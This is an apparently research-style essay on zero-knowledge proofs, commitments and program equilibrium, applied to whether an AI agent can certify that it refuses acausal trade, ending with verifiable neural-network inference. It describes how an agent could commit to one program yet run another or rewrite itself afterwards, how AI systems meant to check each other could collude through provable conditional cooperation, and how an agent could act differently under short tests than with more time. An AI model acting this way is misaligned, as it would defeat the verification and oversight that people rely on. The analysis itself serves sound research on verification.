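A zero-knowledge proof is a protocol in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. It has three properties. Completeness means an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. Proof soundness means a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

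Claus Schnorr's 1991 protocol is simple enough to work through by hand with small numbers. The public numbers are a prime p = 23, a base g = 2, and q = 11. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so exponents matter only modulo 11. The prover has a secret exponent, 7. She computes 2⁷ = 128, publishes its remainder modulo 23, which is 13, and wants to show that she knows the exponent that produced it.

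1. She picks a random number called a nonce, say 5, and sends 2⁵, which is 9 modulo 23.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, say 3.
3. She sends the response 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which is 4 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks whether 2⁴ equals 9 × 13³ modulo 23. The left side is 16. On the right, 13³ is 12, and 9 × 12 = 108, which is also 16. The verifier accepts.

The two sides agree because the response is the nonce plus three times the secret, so raising 2 to that power gives 2⁵ × (2⁷)³. The verifier can calculate this product from the 9 and the 13 without knowing the nonce or the secret.

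Suppose the prover, having sent 9, could also have answered a challenge of 5. The right response would have been 5 + 5 × 7 = 40, which is 7 modulo 11. The two responses, 7 and 4, differ by 3, and the two challenges differ by 2. Dividing 3 by 2 modulo 11 gives 7, which is the secret. So anyone who can answer two different challenges after the same first message can calculate the secret. A prover who can't calculate it can answer at most one challenge. Her chance of success is 1 in 11 here, and negligible when q is large. For the same reason, an honest prover must never use the same nonce twice.

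### Why a forged conversation matters

Someone who doesn't know the secret can still produce a transcript that passes the check if he can pick the challenge first. Suppose he picks a challenge of 3 and a response of 8. To pass the check, his first message must be 2⁸ divided by 13³, which is 3 divided by 12 modulo 23. Dividing by 12 is the same as multiplying by 2, because 12 × 2 = 24, which is 1 modulo 23, so his first message is 6. The check passes because 2⁸ and 6 × 12 are both 3 modulo 23.

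The forged transcript reads 6, 3, 8, and the real one reads 9, 3, 4. If the forger picks his challenge and response at random, each possible transcript is exactly as likely to come from him as from a real conversation. A verifier therefore learns nothing from the real prover that he couldn't have written himself, which is what "zero knowledge" means. Cryptographers call the forging procedure a simulator, a term unrelated here to agents that simulate other agents. According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, a protocol is zero-knowledge if for every efficient verifier there is a simulator whose output can't be efficiently distinguished from the real conversation. Schnorr's protocol in this form meets a weaker standard, because the argument above covers only verifiers who choose the challenge at random as instructed.

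The live conversation still convinces the verifier because he knows he chose the 3 after receiving the 9. A recording wouldn't convince anyone else, because they couldn't tell which number came first.

The prover can replace a live verifier with a hash function, which turns any message into a number that nobody can predict without computing it. She uses the hash of her first message as the challenge. A forger can no longer pick the challenge first, because changing the first message changes the challenge. This technique, called the Fiat–Shamir transform, produces a single message that anyone can check.

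Some non-interactive proofs are also succinct, meaning short and quick to check. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) gives the statement usually proved as "I executed this program on this input and obtained this output." The verifier can check the proof in milliseconds even if the program ran for hours. The prover has to do far more work, starting with expressing the computation as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications. Building these circuits by hand is laborious and error-prone. If a circuit omits a necessary check, a prover may be able to produce a valid proof of a wrong result without breaking any cryptography.

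### Three statements about a committed program

Suppose Clippy has published a commitment to its decision program. It might want to prove any of the following:

1. The committed program, given this input, produced this output.
2. The committed program refuses in every case in a certain finite test set.
3. The committed program always refuses.

Succinct proofs were designed to show what a program returned on a particular input. Clippy receives the payoffs and a description of Stapley, runs the program, and proves that it returned "defect". This shows very little about what the program would do on other inputs. For example, an EDT program that defects when it has a 54% chance of matching Stapley's choice will cooperate at 56%. Clippy also shouldn't choose the input.

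The second statement repeats the first for a set of cases, one for each situation that worries the designers, such as the button game or counterfactual mugging. If Clippy knows the cases before it commits, it can write a program that recognises them and refuses only there. Clippy should therefore commit first, and the verifier should then draw the cases at random. A program that accepts deals in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests. To be equally confident of catching a program that accepts a deal in one case in a million, the verifier would need about three million tests. Even then, a partner who wants a deal won't pick cases at random but will search for one the program accepts.

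Only the third statement rules out such exceptions. Disproving it is much easier than proving it, because a single input on which the program accepts is enough. Someone who found such an input for a public program could prove in zero knowledge that it exists, without revealing how to exploit the program. *Cheesecloth* (2023) applies this idea to security vulnerabilities in real software. Checking inputs one by one cannot prove that no such input exists if there are infinitely many to check.

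### What Rice's theorem rules out

No program can take the code of an arbitrary agent and correctly report whether the agent always refuses. Given any program M, we can build an agent that runs M for n steps when somebody offers it n paperclips, accepting the offer if M has stopped by then and refusing otherwise. This agent always refuses exactly when M never stops, and no program can determine that for every M.

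This agent always gives an answer, and it refuses every offer exactly when M never stops. A program that could determine whether any agent refuses every offer could therefore determine whether any program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none have.

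The theorem concerns tests that have to work on every program. It is still possible to prove something about one particular program, especially if its designers wrote it with the proof in mind. In the staples and paperclips game, for example, a CDT program compares 10p for cooperating with 10p + 1 for defecting, where p is the probability that Stapley cooperates. Since 10p + 1 is always greater, the program always defects. This proof covers every value of p, which no finite set of tests could do. An EDT program can't be proved to always defect in the same game, because it cooperates when its choice is correlated closely enough with Stapley's.

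Berrang and colleagues require that their method for producing such proofs never certify a system that violates its specification, but they allow it to fail to certify a system that complies. So an agent that can't produce a certificate may still refuse acausal trade.

### Proving in zero knowledge that a proof exists

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finding one can be very hard, but a simple program called a proof checker can verify it. The agent can therefore establish the third statement about itself by proving the first statement about the checker. It shows that it knows a program and a random number that together produce the published commitment, and a formal proof, accepted by the checker, that this program always refuses. It does this without revealing the program, the number or the proof to the verifier.

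This works for any property that has a formal proof of manageable length. *Cheesecloth* notes that zero-knowledge protocols exist for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. The prover searches for the formal proof beforehand, in private. *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2025) describes the same separation between finding a proof and checking it for private software in general. It also presents Crêpe, a system that applies this approach to regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. With Crêpe, the owner of two secret patterns can prove that they match exactly the same texts without revealing the patterns or the proof.

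Berrang and colleagues instead make part of the evidence public. Their systems move between states, and their specifications describe what must happen as a system runs indefinitely. For a rule such as "never accept a deal", the public certificate amounts to a list of safe states. The system must start in a safe state, and no transition may lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. The transitions are secret, so the owner proves the second condition in zero knowledge.

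They built two versions. Within a two-hour limit, one could handle systems of about 4,000 states with any structure, and the other could handle about two million states if the owner could write the system as simple linear rules. The systems were models of network protocols and a scheduler. A program with just 21 bits of memory can have about two million states, so a decision procedure that reasons about other agents would need a much more compact description.

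A public certificate can also reveal more than its owner intends. In the extreme case, if only one system fits both the certificate and the specification, anyone who can check the proof can work out the secret. Berrang and colleagues leave preventing this as an open problem. An agent that wanted to hide its decision procedure would have to prove a property that many procedures share.

### Auctions with hidden rules

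Canetti and colleagues come closest to what a refusing agent would need, although their subject is auctions and contracts. Economists call the rules of an auction a mechanism. A seller normally commits to a mechanism by announcing it, but this may reveal secrets such as her costs. She could instead find somebody trustworthy to keep the secret. Goethe tried this when he gave his lawyer a sealed minimum price for a manuscript to find out what his publisher would pay, but the lawyer told the publisher the price.

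Their protocol doesn't need the lawyer. Suppose prices run from 0 to 7, and the seller's secret price is 6, or 110 in binary. She commits to each of the three bits with the powers of 2 and 3 described earlier. The buyer then reports that the item is worth 4 to him. There is no sale, but the seller has to prove that her price is at least 5, or 101 in binary, without revealing the price. A three-bit number is at least 101 if its first bit is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. So she has to prove that her first commitment is to a 1 and that at least one of the others is too.

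A commitment to a 1 is a power of 3 whose exponent she knows, so she can use Schnorr's protocol to prove that the first bit is 1. To prove that at least one of the others is 1, she uses the forger's trick. She knows such an exponent for the second bit but not for the third, so she holds a real conversation about the second and forges one about the third by choosing its challenge in advance. The buyer sends a single number, and her two challenges must add up to it. She can therefore choose only one of them freely, so at least one of the conversations must be real, but the buyer can't tell which. He learns only that the price is above 4.

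Canetti and colleagues then prove that this is possible for any mechanism, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard. The seller first sends a commitment to the mechanism and a zero-knowledge proof that the mechanism has a certain property, such as giving buyers no reason to lie about what the item is worth to them. After the buyers report their values, she announces the outcome and proves that the committed mechanism produces it. If she cheats, the chance that she goes undetected is tiny, and the protocol's designers can set it. The buyers need not trust anyone, and the simplest versions of the protocol could run on a smartwatch.

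An earlier version of their paper also showed how players in a game could commit to hidden strategies and prove only certain properties of them. With a small change, an agent could use this approach to certify that it refuses acausal trade. The agent would commit to its decision program instead of a mechanism, prove that the program always refuses, and attach to each later decision a proof that the program made it.

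Canetti and colleagues don't consider needing a formal proof much of a restriction, because a designer who knows that a mechanism has a property must have some argument for it. That is reasonable for rules that somebody wrote down, but the developers of a trained neural network usually have no comparable argument about how it makes decisions.

### Checking encrypted source code

A LessWrong user proposed another method, called "zero knowledge cooperation". It was meant to help agents show that they would cooperate, but it would work equally well for showing that they would refuse. It relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets someone run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it and get an encrypted result.

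Suppose A wants to convince B that its source code has some property.

1. A encrypts its source code with its own key and sends it to B.
2. B runs a checking program on the encrypted code. The program outputs 1 if the code has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and signs the answer with B's secret key. B can't read the result, because it is still encrypted with A's key.
3. B sends the result to A, which decrypts it. A makes sure that it contains only a single bit and a signature, and sends it back.
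4. B recognises its own signature. A couldn't have forged it, so the answer must have come from B's checking program.

B never sees the source code, and A can't lie about the answer. But A can check only that the answer is a 0 or a 1, not which program B ran to get it. B can therefore extract any one bit it likes, such as whether A would pay a ransom of $500,000, which is the kind of secret the protocol was supposed to protect. If A agrees to repeat the protocol, B can halve the range of possible ransom limits each time, and 20 rounds are enough to find A's limit to the nearest dollar in a range of about $1 million.

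The protocol's inventor pointed out this flaw himself. He wanted a way for both sides to be sure which program had run, but couldn't think of one. A commenter worried that B could get further answers without A's help by comparing new encrypted results with one it already knew to be a 1. The inventor replied that this wouldn't work if the encryption scheme added fresh randomness each time.

The signature may leak more than one bit. In a signature based on Schnorr's protocol, the response is the nonce plus the challenge times the secret key. B knows its own key, so it can compute the nonce from the signature. With the numbers used earlier, a response of 4, a challenge of 3 and a key of 7 give the nonce 5. B's program could use a piece of A's source code as the nonce, and A would see only an ordinary signature.

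A can avoid these leaks by doing the checking itself. It commits to its program and proves an agreed property in zero knowledge, as in the hidden auctions, so B never runs anything on A's code. This approach is also likely to be more practical, since the inventor of the encrypted check considered homomorphic encryption far too slow and only wanted to show that such a check was possible.

### Does the property capture acausal trade?

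A zero-knowledge proof establishes one exact statement and nothing else. Canetti and colleagues consider this a main obstacle to using such proofs in practice, because in many applications it isn't clear what that statement should be. They chose auctions partly because economists widely agree on which properties matter. They also warn that some rules can't be formalised, for example when a regulator cares more about the spirit of a law than its wording. In those cases, somebody may have to inspect the mechanism itself.

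There is no comparable agreement about acausal trade. "Always outputs 'defect'" is easy to formalise for the staples and paperclips game, and the algebra above proves that a CDT program has this property. But an agent using the same decision rule joins the deal in the two-message game if it expects its partner to send the deal message. A proof about one game doesn't carry over to other games, and nobody can list all the games in advance.

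A more general property might require the program to return the same output for any two inputs that differ only in how closely the partner's choice correlates with the agent's. A CDT program has this property and an EDT program doesn't, so it seems to correctly separate programs that refuse acausal trade from those that accept it.

The proof still lets several deals through, including those a CDT agent joins because its partner has committed first or because it thinks it may be in a simulation. An updateless agent could also work out in advance that trading with Stapley is best, then commit to a one-line program that always makes staples. That program's output doesn't depend on the correlation or on anything else, and the proof doesn't cover the reasoning that took place before the commitment.

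The property also assumes that the program receives the correlation as a separate input. A capable agent would more likely infer it from other information, such as a partner's source code or the history of its design. There might then be no two inputs that differ only in the correlation, in which case the program would satisfy the requirement trivially. To fix this, the designers would need a formal account of when one agent's choice depends on another's, the part of functional decision theory that nobody knows how to construct in general.

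### Is the committed program the one that runs?

A commitment is binding in that the agent can't open it to a different program, but it doesn't oblige the agent to run the program it committed to. Clippy could commit to a program, prove that it always defects, and then use a different program to make its decisions. The proposal for the encrypted check mentions this problem in a footnote and treats it as a separate matter.

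*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) finds the same difficulty in research on cooperation between AI systems. Some learning methods assume that each agent can see the other's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In practice, each would need proof that the other was running the parameters it had reported. Agents that don't want to reveal their parameters may ask a mediator to vouch for those parameters, but the mediator can take bribes to misreport them.

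Sun and colleagues describe two ways to hold an agent to a commitment. The agent can supply a cryptographic proof with every action, or others can monitor it and punish the violations they catch. The second takes fewer resources but works badly when a single violation can be very profitable, because the gain may exceed any penalty. They mention an incident in which someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a $20 million loss.

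Attaching a proof to every action works for an auction because the seller's announcement is the action, so the buyer sees if she names the wrong price. Clippy's action is to make staples or paperclips, possibly unobserved. It can run the committed program, get the answer "defect", send a valid proof of this, and make ten staples anyway. The proof shows that the program produced that output, but not that the output controlled the factory or that no second program was running alongside it.

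Self-modification causes the same problem later. A CDT agent could honestly commit to its program on Monday and rewrite itself on Tuesday, and its proof about Monday's program would still be valid. Berrang and colleagues use commitments to stop a prover from swapping the system under analysis for another, but they list the security of commitments made before and after a proof among the open questions.

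Someone could close this gap by controlling the hardware, so that the machine runs only the committed program and only that machine can operate the factory. The verifier would then have to trust whoever built and inspected the hardware, much as Goethe trusted his lawyer.

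## Who can check a proof, and whether secrecy prevents a deal

A certificate of refusal is useful only if it reaches somebody. Auction protocols can assume it will, because the buyer and seller are already exchanging messages, but the parties to an acausal trade can't send each other anything. If Clippy wants to convince Stapley, in another universe, that it refuses all deals, it has no way to deliver the certificate. No published work seems to apply this point to certificates, though it follows from how the proofs work.

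1. A proof can persuade Stapley only if Stapley has it or can predict what it contains.
2. Stapley can't receive the proof or send a challenge, because no signal passes between the two agents.
3. Stapley would therefore have to predict Clippy's messages. These depend on Clippy's program and its secret random numbers, so predicting them takes an exact model of Clippy.
4. If Stapley has such a model, it can run it on the staples and paperclips game and see what Clippy does. The proof would tell it nothing more.

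It doesn't help either if Stapley predicts only that Clippy has published a valid certificate, and not what is in it. An agent that trades couldn't have produced one, so Stapley would expect a certificate only if it already thought that Clippy refused.

### Could Stapley derive the proof by itself?

A non-interactive proof is a single string of symbols, and the rules for checking it are the same in every universe. Perhaps Stapley could find a proof by trying every string until one passed the check, in the way that two mathematicians who never meet can prove the same theorem.

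But the proof is about a particular commitment, which Clippy computed from its program and a random number, and Stapley doesn't know which commitment is Clippy's. Stapley could write a program that always refuses, commit to it and prove that it refuses, but that proof would be about Stapley's own program.

Even knowing Clippy's commitment wouldn't be enough. In the bit scheme described earlier, the number 9 is a power of both 2 and 3, so it could be a commitment to a 0 or a 1. With enough computing power, Stapley could open Clippy's whole commitment as a program that refuses or as one that trades, and construct a valid proof for either. A proof is evidence about Clippy only because Clippy presumably lacks the computing power to switch programs after committing to one. A proof that Stapley finds by brute force is therefore no evidence about Clippy. Other schemes allow only one opening, but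 then Stapley could find the program by the same search and read it directly.

Stapley can prove many theorems without any contact, including that every CDT program defects in this game, but it cannot establish by mathematics alone that Clippy runs a CDT program.

### Who could use a certificate

A non-interactive proof needs only one-way contact, so if light from Clippy can reach Stapley but nothing can return, Clippy could still broadcast its commitment and proof. Two agents about to lose contact could exchange certificates first, though either might rewrite itself afterwards. An agent that is simulating another doesn't need a certificate, because it already has the other's program and is running it.

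Developers can check their own agent by reading its code and an ordinary formal proof, but they might need a zero-knowledge proof to convince an outside auditor without handing over the code. The other possible users are agents that can exchange messages with the agent making the proof. In the two-message game, for example, a partner commits to the deal message because it expects a CDT agent to follow. If the agent could first prove that it ignores such commitments, the partner would do better by being honest.

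Certificates therefore help against partners that can make causal offers and threats, but not against the distant partners that acausal trade was defined for.

### Programs that read each other

A channel that lets agents prove they will refuse a deal also lets them prove they will accept one. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers games in which each player submits a program that can read the text of the other player's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

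If Clippy and Stapley both submit this program, each gets 10. A player that submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The text that Clippy submits affects what Stapley's program does, so a CDT agent, which refuses the original trade, has a purely causal reason to accept this one.

Tennenholtz also proves that programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the staples and paperclips game, that minimum is 1. If Stapley always makes ten paperclips and Clippy makes staples only 10% of the time, Clippy gets 10.9 on average and Stapley gets 1, no more than if both defected. This is also a program equilibrium, so being able to read each other's code doesn't guarantee a fair deal.

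Requiring identical text is fragile. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that two researchers independently invented the same program in the 1980s. One wrote it in BASIC and the other as a mathematical formula, so the two versions would have defected against each other.

FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, avoids this problem. Two FairBots cooperate with each other instead of waiting forever, and Löb's theorem explains why. It says that if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S. Suppose S is the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S has a proof, each FairBot can prove that the other will cooperate, so both do. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S.

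1. A proof of A would make the second FairBot cooperate, so B would be true. Likewise, a proof of B would make A true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would supply a proof of each, so both would be true.
3. The system can therefore prove that if "A and B" has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove "A and B".
4. Both FairBots find their proofs and cooperate.

This works even if the two programs are in different languages and search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could gain more by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. LaVictoire and colleagues caution that a perfectly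 reliable exchange of source code is artificial, and that the proofs might take far too long to find.

### A wary program that trades

It is hard to tell by reading such a program whether it will refuse. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies two programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. DUPOC, a version of FairBot, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

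If the length limit is large enough, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect. In both cases the prediction is self-fulfilling, and a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that a short enough proof exists. Two CUPODs, for example, each find a proof that the other will defect, so both defect. CUPOD sounds friendlier, so one would expect the reverse. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, roughly 95% predicted defection.

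Two agents that follow the rule "defect unless you can prove that the other side will cooperate" will trade with each other, even though a designer might well write that rule to make an agent refuse deals.

The limit on proof length also affects what an agent does. A CUPOD limited to proofs of ten characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because the proof of defection doesn't fit in ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. An agent could therefore behave differently in a quick test than when it has more time to think.

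Critch and colleagues conjectured that when a DUPOC meets a CUPOD, the DUPOC defects and the CUPOD cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a proof system in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two must make opposite choices. DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so it never cooperates with a defector. DUPOC must therefore be the one that defects. In the staples and paperclips game, DUPOC would get 11 and CUPOD nothing.

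### Proving refusal and proving willingness

Clippy's proof affects Stapley's incentives differently depending on what it proves. Stapley's payoffs, in staples, are:

| What Clippy proves | Stapley cooperates | Stapley defects |
|---|---|---|
| It always refuses | 0 | 1 |
| It always cooperates | 10 | 11 |
| It cooperates only if Stapley provably does | 10 | 1 |

Stapley defects in the first two cases and cooperates in the third. If Clippy proves it will refuse, there is no reason to make it an offer. If Clippy proves it will give unconditionally, Stapley can take the ten staples and give nothing back, as PrudentBot would. Stapley has a reason to cooperate only when Clippy's promise is conditional.

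Zero-knowledge proofs could also help an agent promise conditional cooperation. Program equilibria normally require agents to reveal all their code. An agent that could prove one property of a program it had committed to could offer a deal while keeping the rest of the code secret. The same cryptography applies to proving refusal, so tools built for either purpose would serve both.

Certificates of refusal may even help willing traders find each other. Suppose 5% of agents would match Stapley's choice and the rest always refuse. Cooperating with an agent picked at random is worth 0.5 to Stapley, so it defects. Now suppose 90% of the refusing agents publish certificates. About 34% of the agents without certificates are willing to trade. Cooperating with an agent picked at random from this group is worth about 3.4 to Stapley, so it cooperates. The refusing agents that didn't publish also receive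 offers they wouldn't have received otherwise.

AI systems that are meant to check each other are colluding when they cooperate in this way. Duclaux and colleagues suggest controlling how much such systems can learn about one another.

### Does hiding the program work?

If proofs and readable code make deals easier, withholding them might prevent deals. It provably does in one setting that Duclaux and colleagues consider, where players see only some information about each other's programs. Suppose each player could replace its program with another that behaves differently but looks the same to its opponent. Then, when each player settles on one program, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so Clippy and Stapley both defect.

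Partial secrecy may not be enough to prevent a deal. Experiments with eight programs playing the prisoner's dilemma varied transparency, which is how much each program learned about its opponent's identity, from nothing (0) to everything (1). They also varied how sure a program had to be that its opponent was suitable before it cooperated. When programs had to be 80% sure, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When programs had to be only 50% sure, the threshold was 0.14 or 0.07, depending on the kind of information they received. These figures come from a small set of programs, and the sharp threshold depends on an assumption about two match-ups whose outcomes nobody has been able to prove.

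The theorem about hidden programs assumes that when one player changes its program, the other player's program stays the same. A CDT agent reasons this way, but an FDT agent facing a near-copy of itself does not, so the theorem doesn't show that hiding the code would make an FDT agent defect.

Making an agent's code unreadable also doesn't prevent a deal based on simulation if the partner can still run the code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes programs that run each other instead of looking for proofs. To avoid simulating each other forever, each program has a small fixed chance of acting without running the other. If that chance is 5%, a chain of simulations between two programs lasts about 20 runs on average.

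An agent could more easily avoid deals with DUPOC, by making its code hard to read. Critch and colleagues note that DUPOC rewards only cooperation it can verify, so it defects against an opponent whose code is too tangled to analyze.

### How accurate a prediction has to be

Suppose Stapley can't read or run Clippy's program and has to guess. Let a be the probability that it guesses correctly, whichever choice Clippy makes, and suppose it cooperates exactly when it expects Clippy to. If Clippy cooperates, it gets ten paperclips when Stapley guesses right, which is worth 10a on average. If Clippy defects, it makes one paperclip and gets ten more when Stapley guesses wrong, which is worth 1 + 10(1 − a). Cooperation pays when

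10a > 1 + 10(1 − a)

or 20a > 11, so a has to be above 55%, the same figure as for an EDT agent facing a near-copy. If the favour is worth F and costs c to return, the condition becomes

a > 1/2 + c / (2F)

For 1,000 paperclips in return for one, 50.05% is enough. Secrecy would therefore have to reduce Stapley's prediction almost to a coin toss.

Stapley has to predict both cooperation and defection accurately. If 95% of agents like Clippy defect, Stapley could always guess "defect" and be right 95% of the time. But then it would never cooperate, so Clippy would gain nothing by cooperating.

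Without an agent's source code, a partner still has many ways to predict its behavior better than chance. For example, anyone can predict, without reading its code, that a chess program built only to win won't accept money to lose. Stapley might similarly know Clippy's goal, or the methods that developers in its position tend to use, and encrypting the code doesn't remove that knowledge. Like a certificate, encryption also affects only parties within reach, because a distant partner could never get hold of the file anyway.

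### Why secrets don't separate similar reasoners

A near-copy can predict Clippy even more easily, by looking at its own reasoning. Suppose Clippy and Stapley run the same decision program, and each has a secret password that plays no part in the decision. Neither can work out the other's password, but both still reach the same conclusion. Oesterheld's near-copies with different childhood memories remain correlated for the same reason.

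Clippy gains nothing by hiding its code from a copy, since the copy already has it. Hiding that they are copies could help if it leaves Stapley with no idea that they think alike. But Stapley only has to think the resemblance is likely enough to justify a deal, and it may judge that by how many agents reason as it does. A secret can weaken the correlation itself only if it affects what Clippy does.

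### Secret coin flips

If Clippy tossed a fair coin that nobody else could predict and always followed the result, no partner could predict its choice more than half the time. But an agent that wants to trade has no reason to toss the coin. Suppose Clippy and its near-copy each cooperate with the same probability s, using independent coins. On average, each gets 10s from the other's choice and 1 − s from its own, for a total of 1 + 9s. This is highest when s is 1, so both would always cooperate.

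The designers would have to force the randomness on Clippy. Suppose that with probability n, a coin overrides whatever Clippy has decided. If Clippy has decided to cooperate, Stapley gets its staples with probability 1 − n/2, and if Clippy has decided to defect, with probability n/2. Suppose Stapley's choice always matches Clippy's decision. The trade is worth making for Stapley if

10(1 − n/2) > 1 + 10(n/2)

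which is the same condition as before, with a equal to 1 − n/2. It holds until n reaches 0.9. The designers would have to randomise nine decisions in ten, and Clippy would then make staples 45% of the time even when it had decided to refuse.

Milder randomness can still disrupt a deal between agents in contact. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice can lend Bob $100,000. Bob's robot will then either split a $40,000 profit with her or steal the loan. Alice can pay $2,000 to analyse the robot before she lends. If the analysis reveals exactly what the robot will do, there is an equilibrium in which Alice and Bob are both better off than they would be without the analysis.

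If the robot uses a secret coin, Alice learns only the odds. In thousands of dollars, lending to a robot that is honest with probability p is worth

20p − 100(1 − p)

which is positive when p is above 83.3%. Bob can therefore lower the robot's honesty almost to that level, and Alice will still lend once she has paid for the analysis. But her expected profit is then too small to cover the $2,000, so she won't pay for it. Without the analysis Bob would do best with a robot that steals, so Alice refuses to lend.

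This result is fragile. If Alice has a third option, a safer arrangement with less profit and less to steal, she will switch to it when the robot's honesty falls below about 88%. Bob would lose from the switch, so he keeps the robot honest enough to prevent it, and if the analysis is cheap, both can profit. Kovařík and colleagues also find games in which the parties need some privacy to cooperate. For example, an agent whose every move is predictable would lose every round of rock-paper-scissors, so it might be unwilling to play.

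Cooperation through Löb's theorem can also work when programs act with some randomness. Critch and colleagues describe programs that cooperate with probability q if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with at least that probability. If q is at least one half and both programs search long enough for a proof, they both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 80% when q = 0.9.

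Secret randomness may instead change the terms of a deal. Suppose Stapley can predict how likely Clippy is to cooperate but not the result of Clippy's coin flip, and will accept any deal that leaves it better off than mutual defection. Clippy can then offer to cooperate just over 10% of the time. Stapley expects slightly more than one staple, and Clippy expects almost 10.9 paperclips. Programs that read each other could sustain nearly the same lopsided outcome.

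### Trading through a shared contract

Nesov, who devised the counterfactual mugging problem, thinks agents can trade acausally without predicting each other in detail. In his view, they can coordinate through a "contract", a small computation that several agents allow to influence part of their behaviour. They decide how much influence to give it before they know its result. Laws and social norms work somewhat like this, since they guide a narrow part of many people's behaviour without requiring them to understand each other.

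Agents that can't communicate can't send each other a contract, so they would have to find the same one independently. This may be possible because a computation, such as 23 + 17, gives the same result no matter who runs it or why. To find a contract, an agent has to consider what sorts of agents might follow it and in what situations, but doesn't need to model any particular one. "Make what the other party values, if enough others would do the same" might be such a contract for Clippy and Stapley.

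One critic asked how you could know that a huge, complicated agent would follow the contract rather than let you waste your resources. In ordinary dealings, you can check at each stage whether the other side has done its part. Nesov replied that the contract itself, rather than you, has to consider who is likely to follow it, and that it should do so without relying on the particular facts of your situation. The critic found this too abstract.

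The critic's question still matters to an agent deciding whether to give the contract any influence. Even if Clippy's decision matches that of every agent that follows the contract, cooperating benefits Clippy only if more than one in ten possible partners follow it, and Nesov's reply doesn't show that so many would. But if Nesov is right that simple contracts are easy to find, secrecy offers little protection. Without seeing Clippy's code, weights or random bits, a partner could still guess that Clippy follows a rule many agents would reach by reasoning alone. To refuse the deal, Clippy has to give that rule no influence over what it makes.

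## Applying the designs to trained neural networks

Clippy's designers can keep a shared contract from influencing it because they write its decision rule. Developers train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs score well, and they never write a decision rule for it. Nobody has identified a group of weights that determines whether the network follows CDT or EDT. Developers therefore have no line of code to replace with AFDT's two steps, no diagram in which to cut LCDT's arrows, and no utility function from which to subtract E(p | ¬X). But they can commit to the weights and prove some things about them, test how the network behaves, and choose what training rewards.

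### Proving what a network computed

A proof about a network's output starts with a commitment to the network's weights. As Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the prover then has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. Some functions are hard to build from addition and multiplication, so the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table. Most of the rest is matrix multiplication, which consists of large sums. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum without adding it up.

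Suppose the prover claims that four committed numbers, 3, 1, 4 and 2, add up to 10. The formula f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y gives all four when x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 4 + 2x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 4 and 6, add up to 10.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, where 4 + 2x is 14. The prover sends f(5, y), which is 8 − 2y. The verifier checks that 8 + 6 is 14.
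3. The verifier picks a random y, say 3, where 8 − 2y is 2. The prover opens the commitment to show that f(5, 3) is also 2.

A prover who claimed 11 would have to send a wrong formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random x from a large range would almost certainly expose her. A sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds.

Proofs need exact whole numbers, but language models normally run on rounded decimals, whose sums can change with the order of addition. One changed token (a word or part of a word) then affects everything after it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with an exact integer version. For the open model Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. A proof about the integer version doesn't apply to the original, so the operator has to run the integer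 version.

On one graphics processor, Solberg's system takes 92.5 seconds to prove a run of 4,096 tokens through this 32-billion-parameter model. The proof is large, at 134.8 MiB, and takes 19 seconds to check. It isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights. It works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. By default, it checks only one token, and it doesn't check the random choices a model makes when sampling words.

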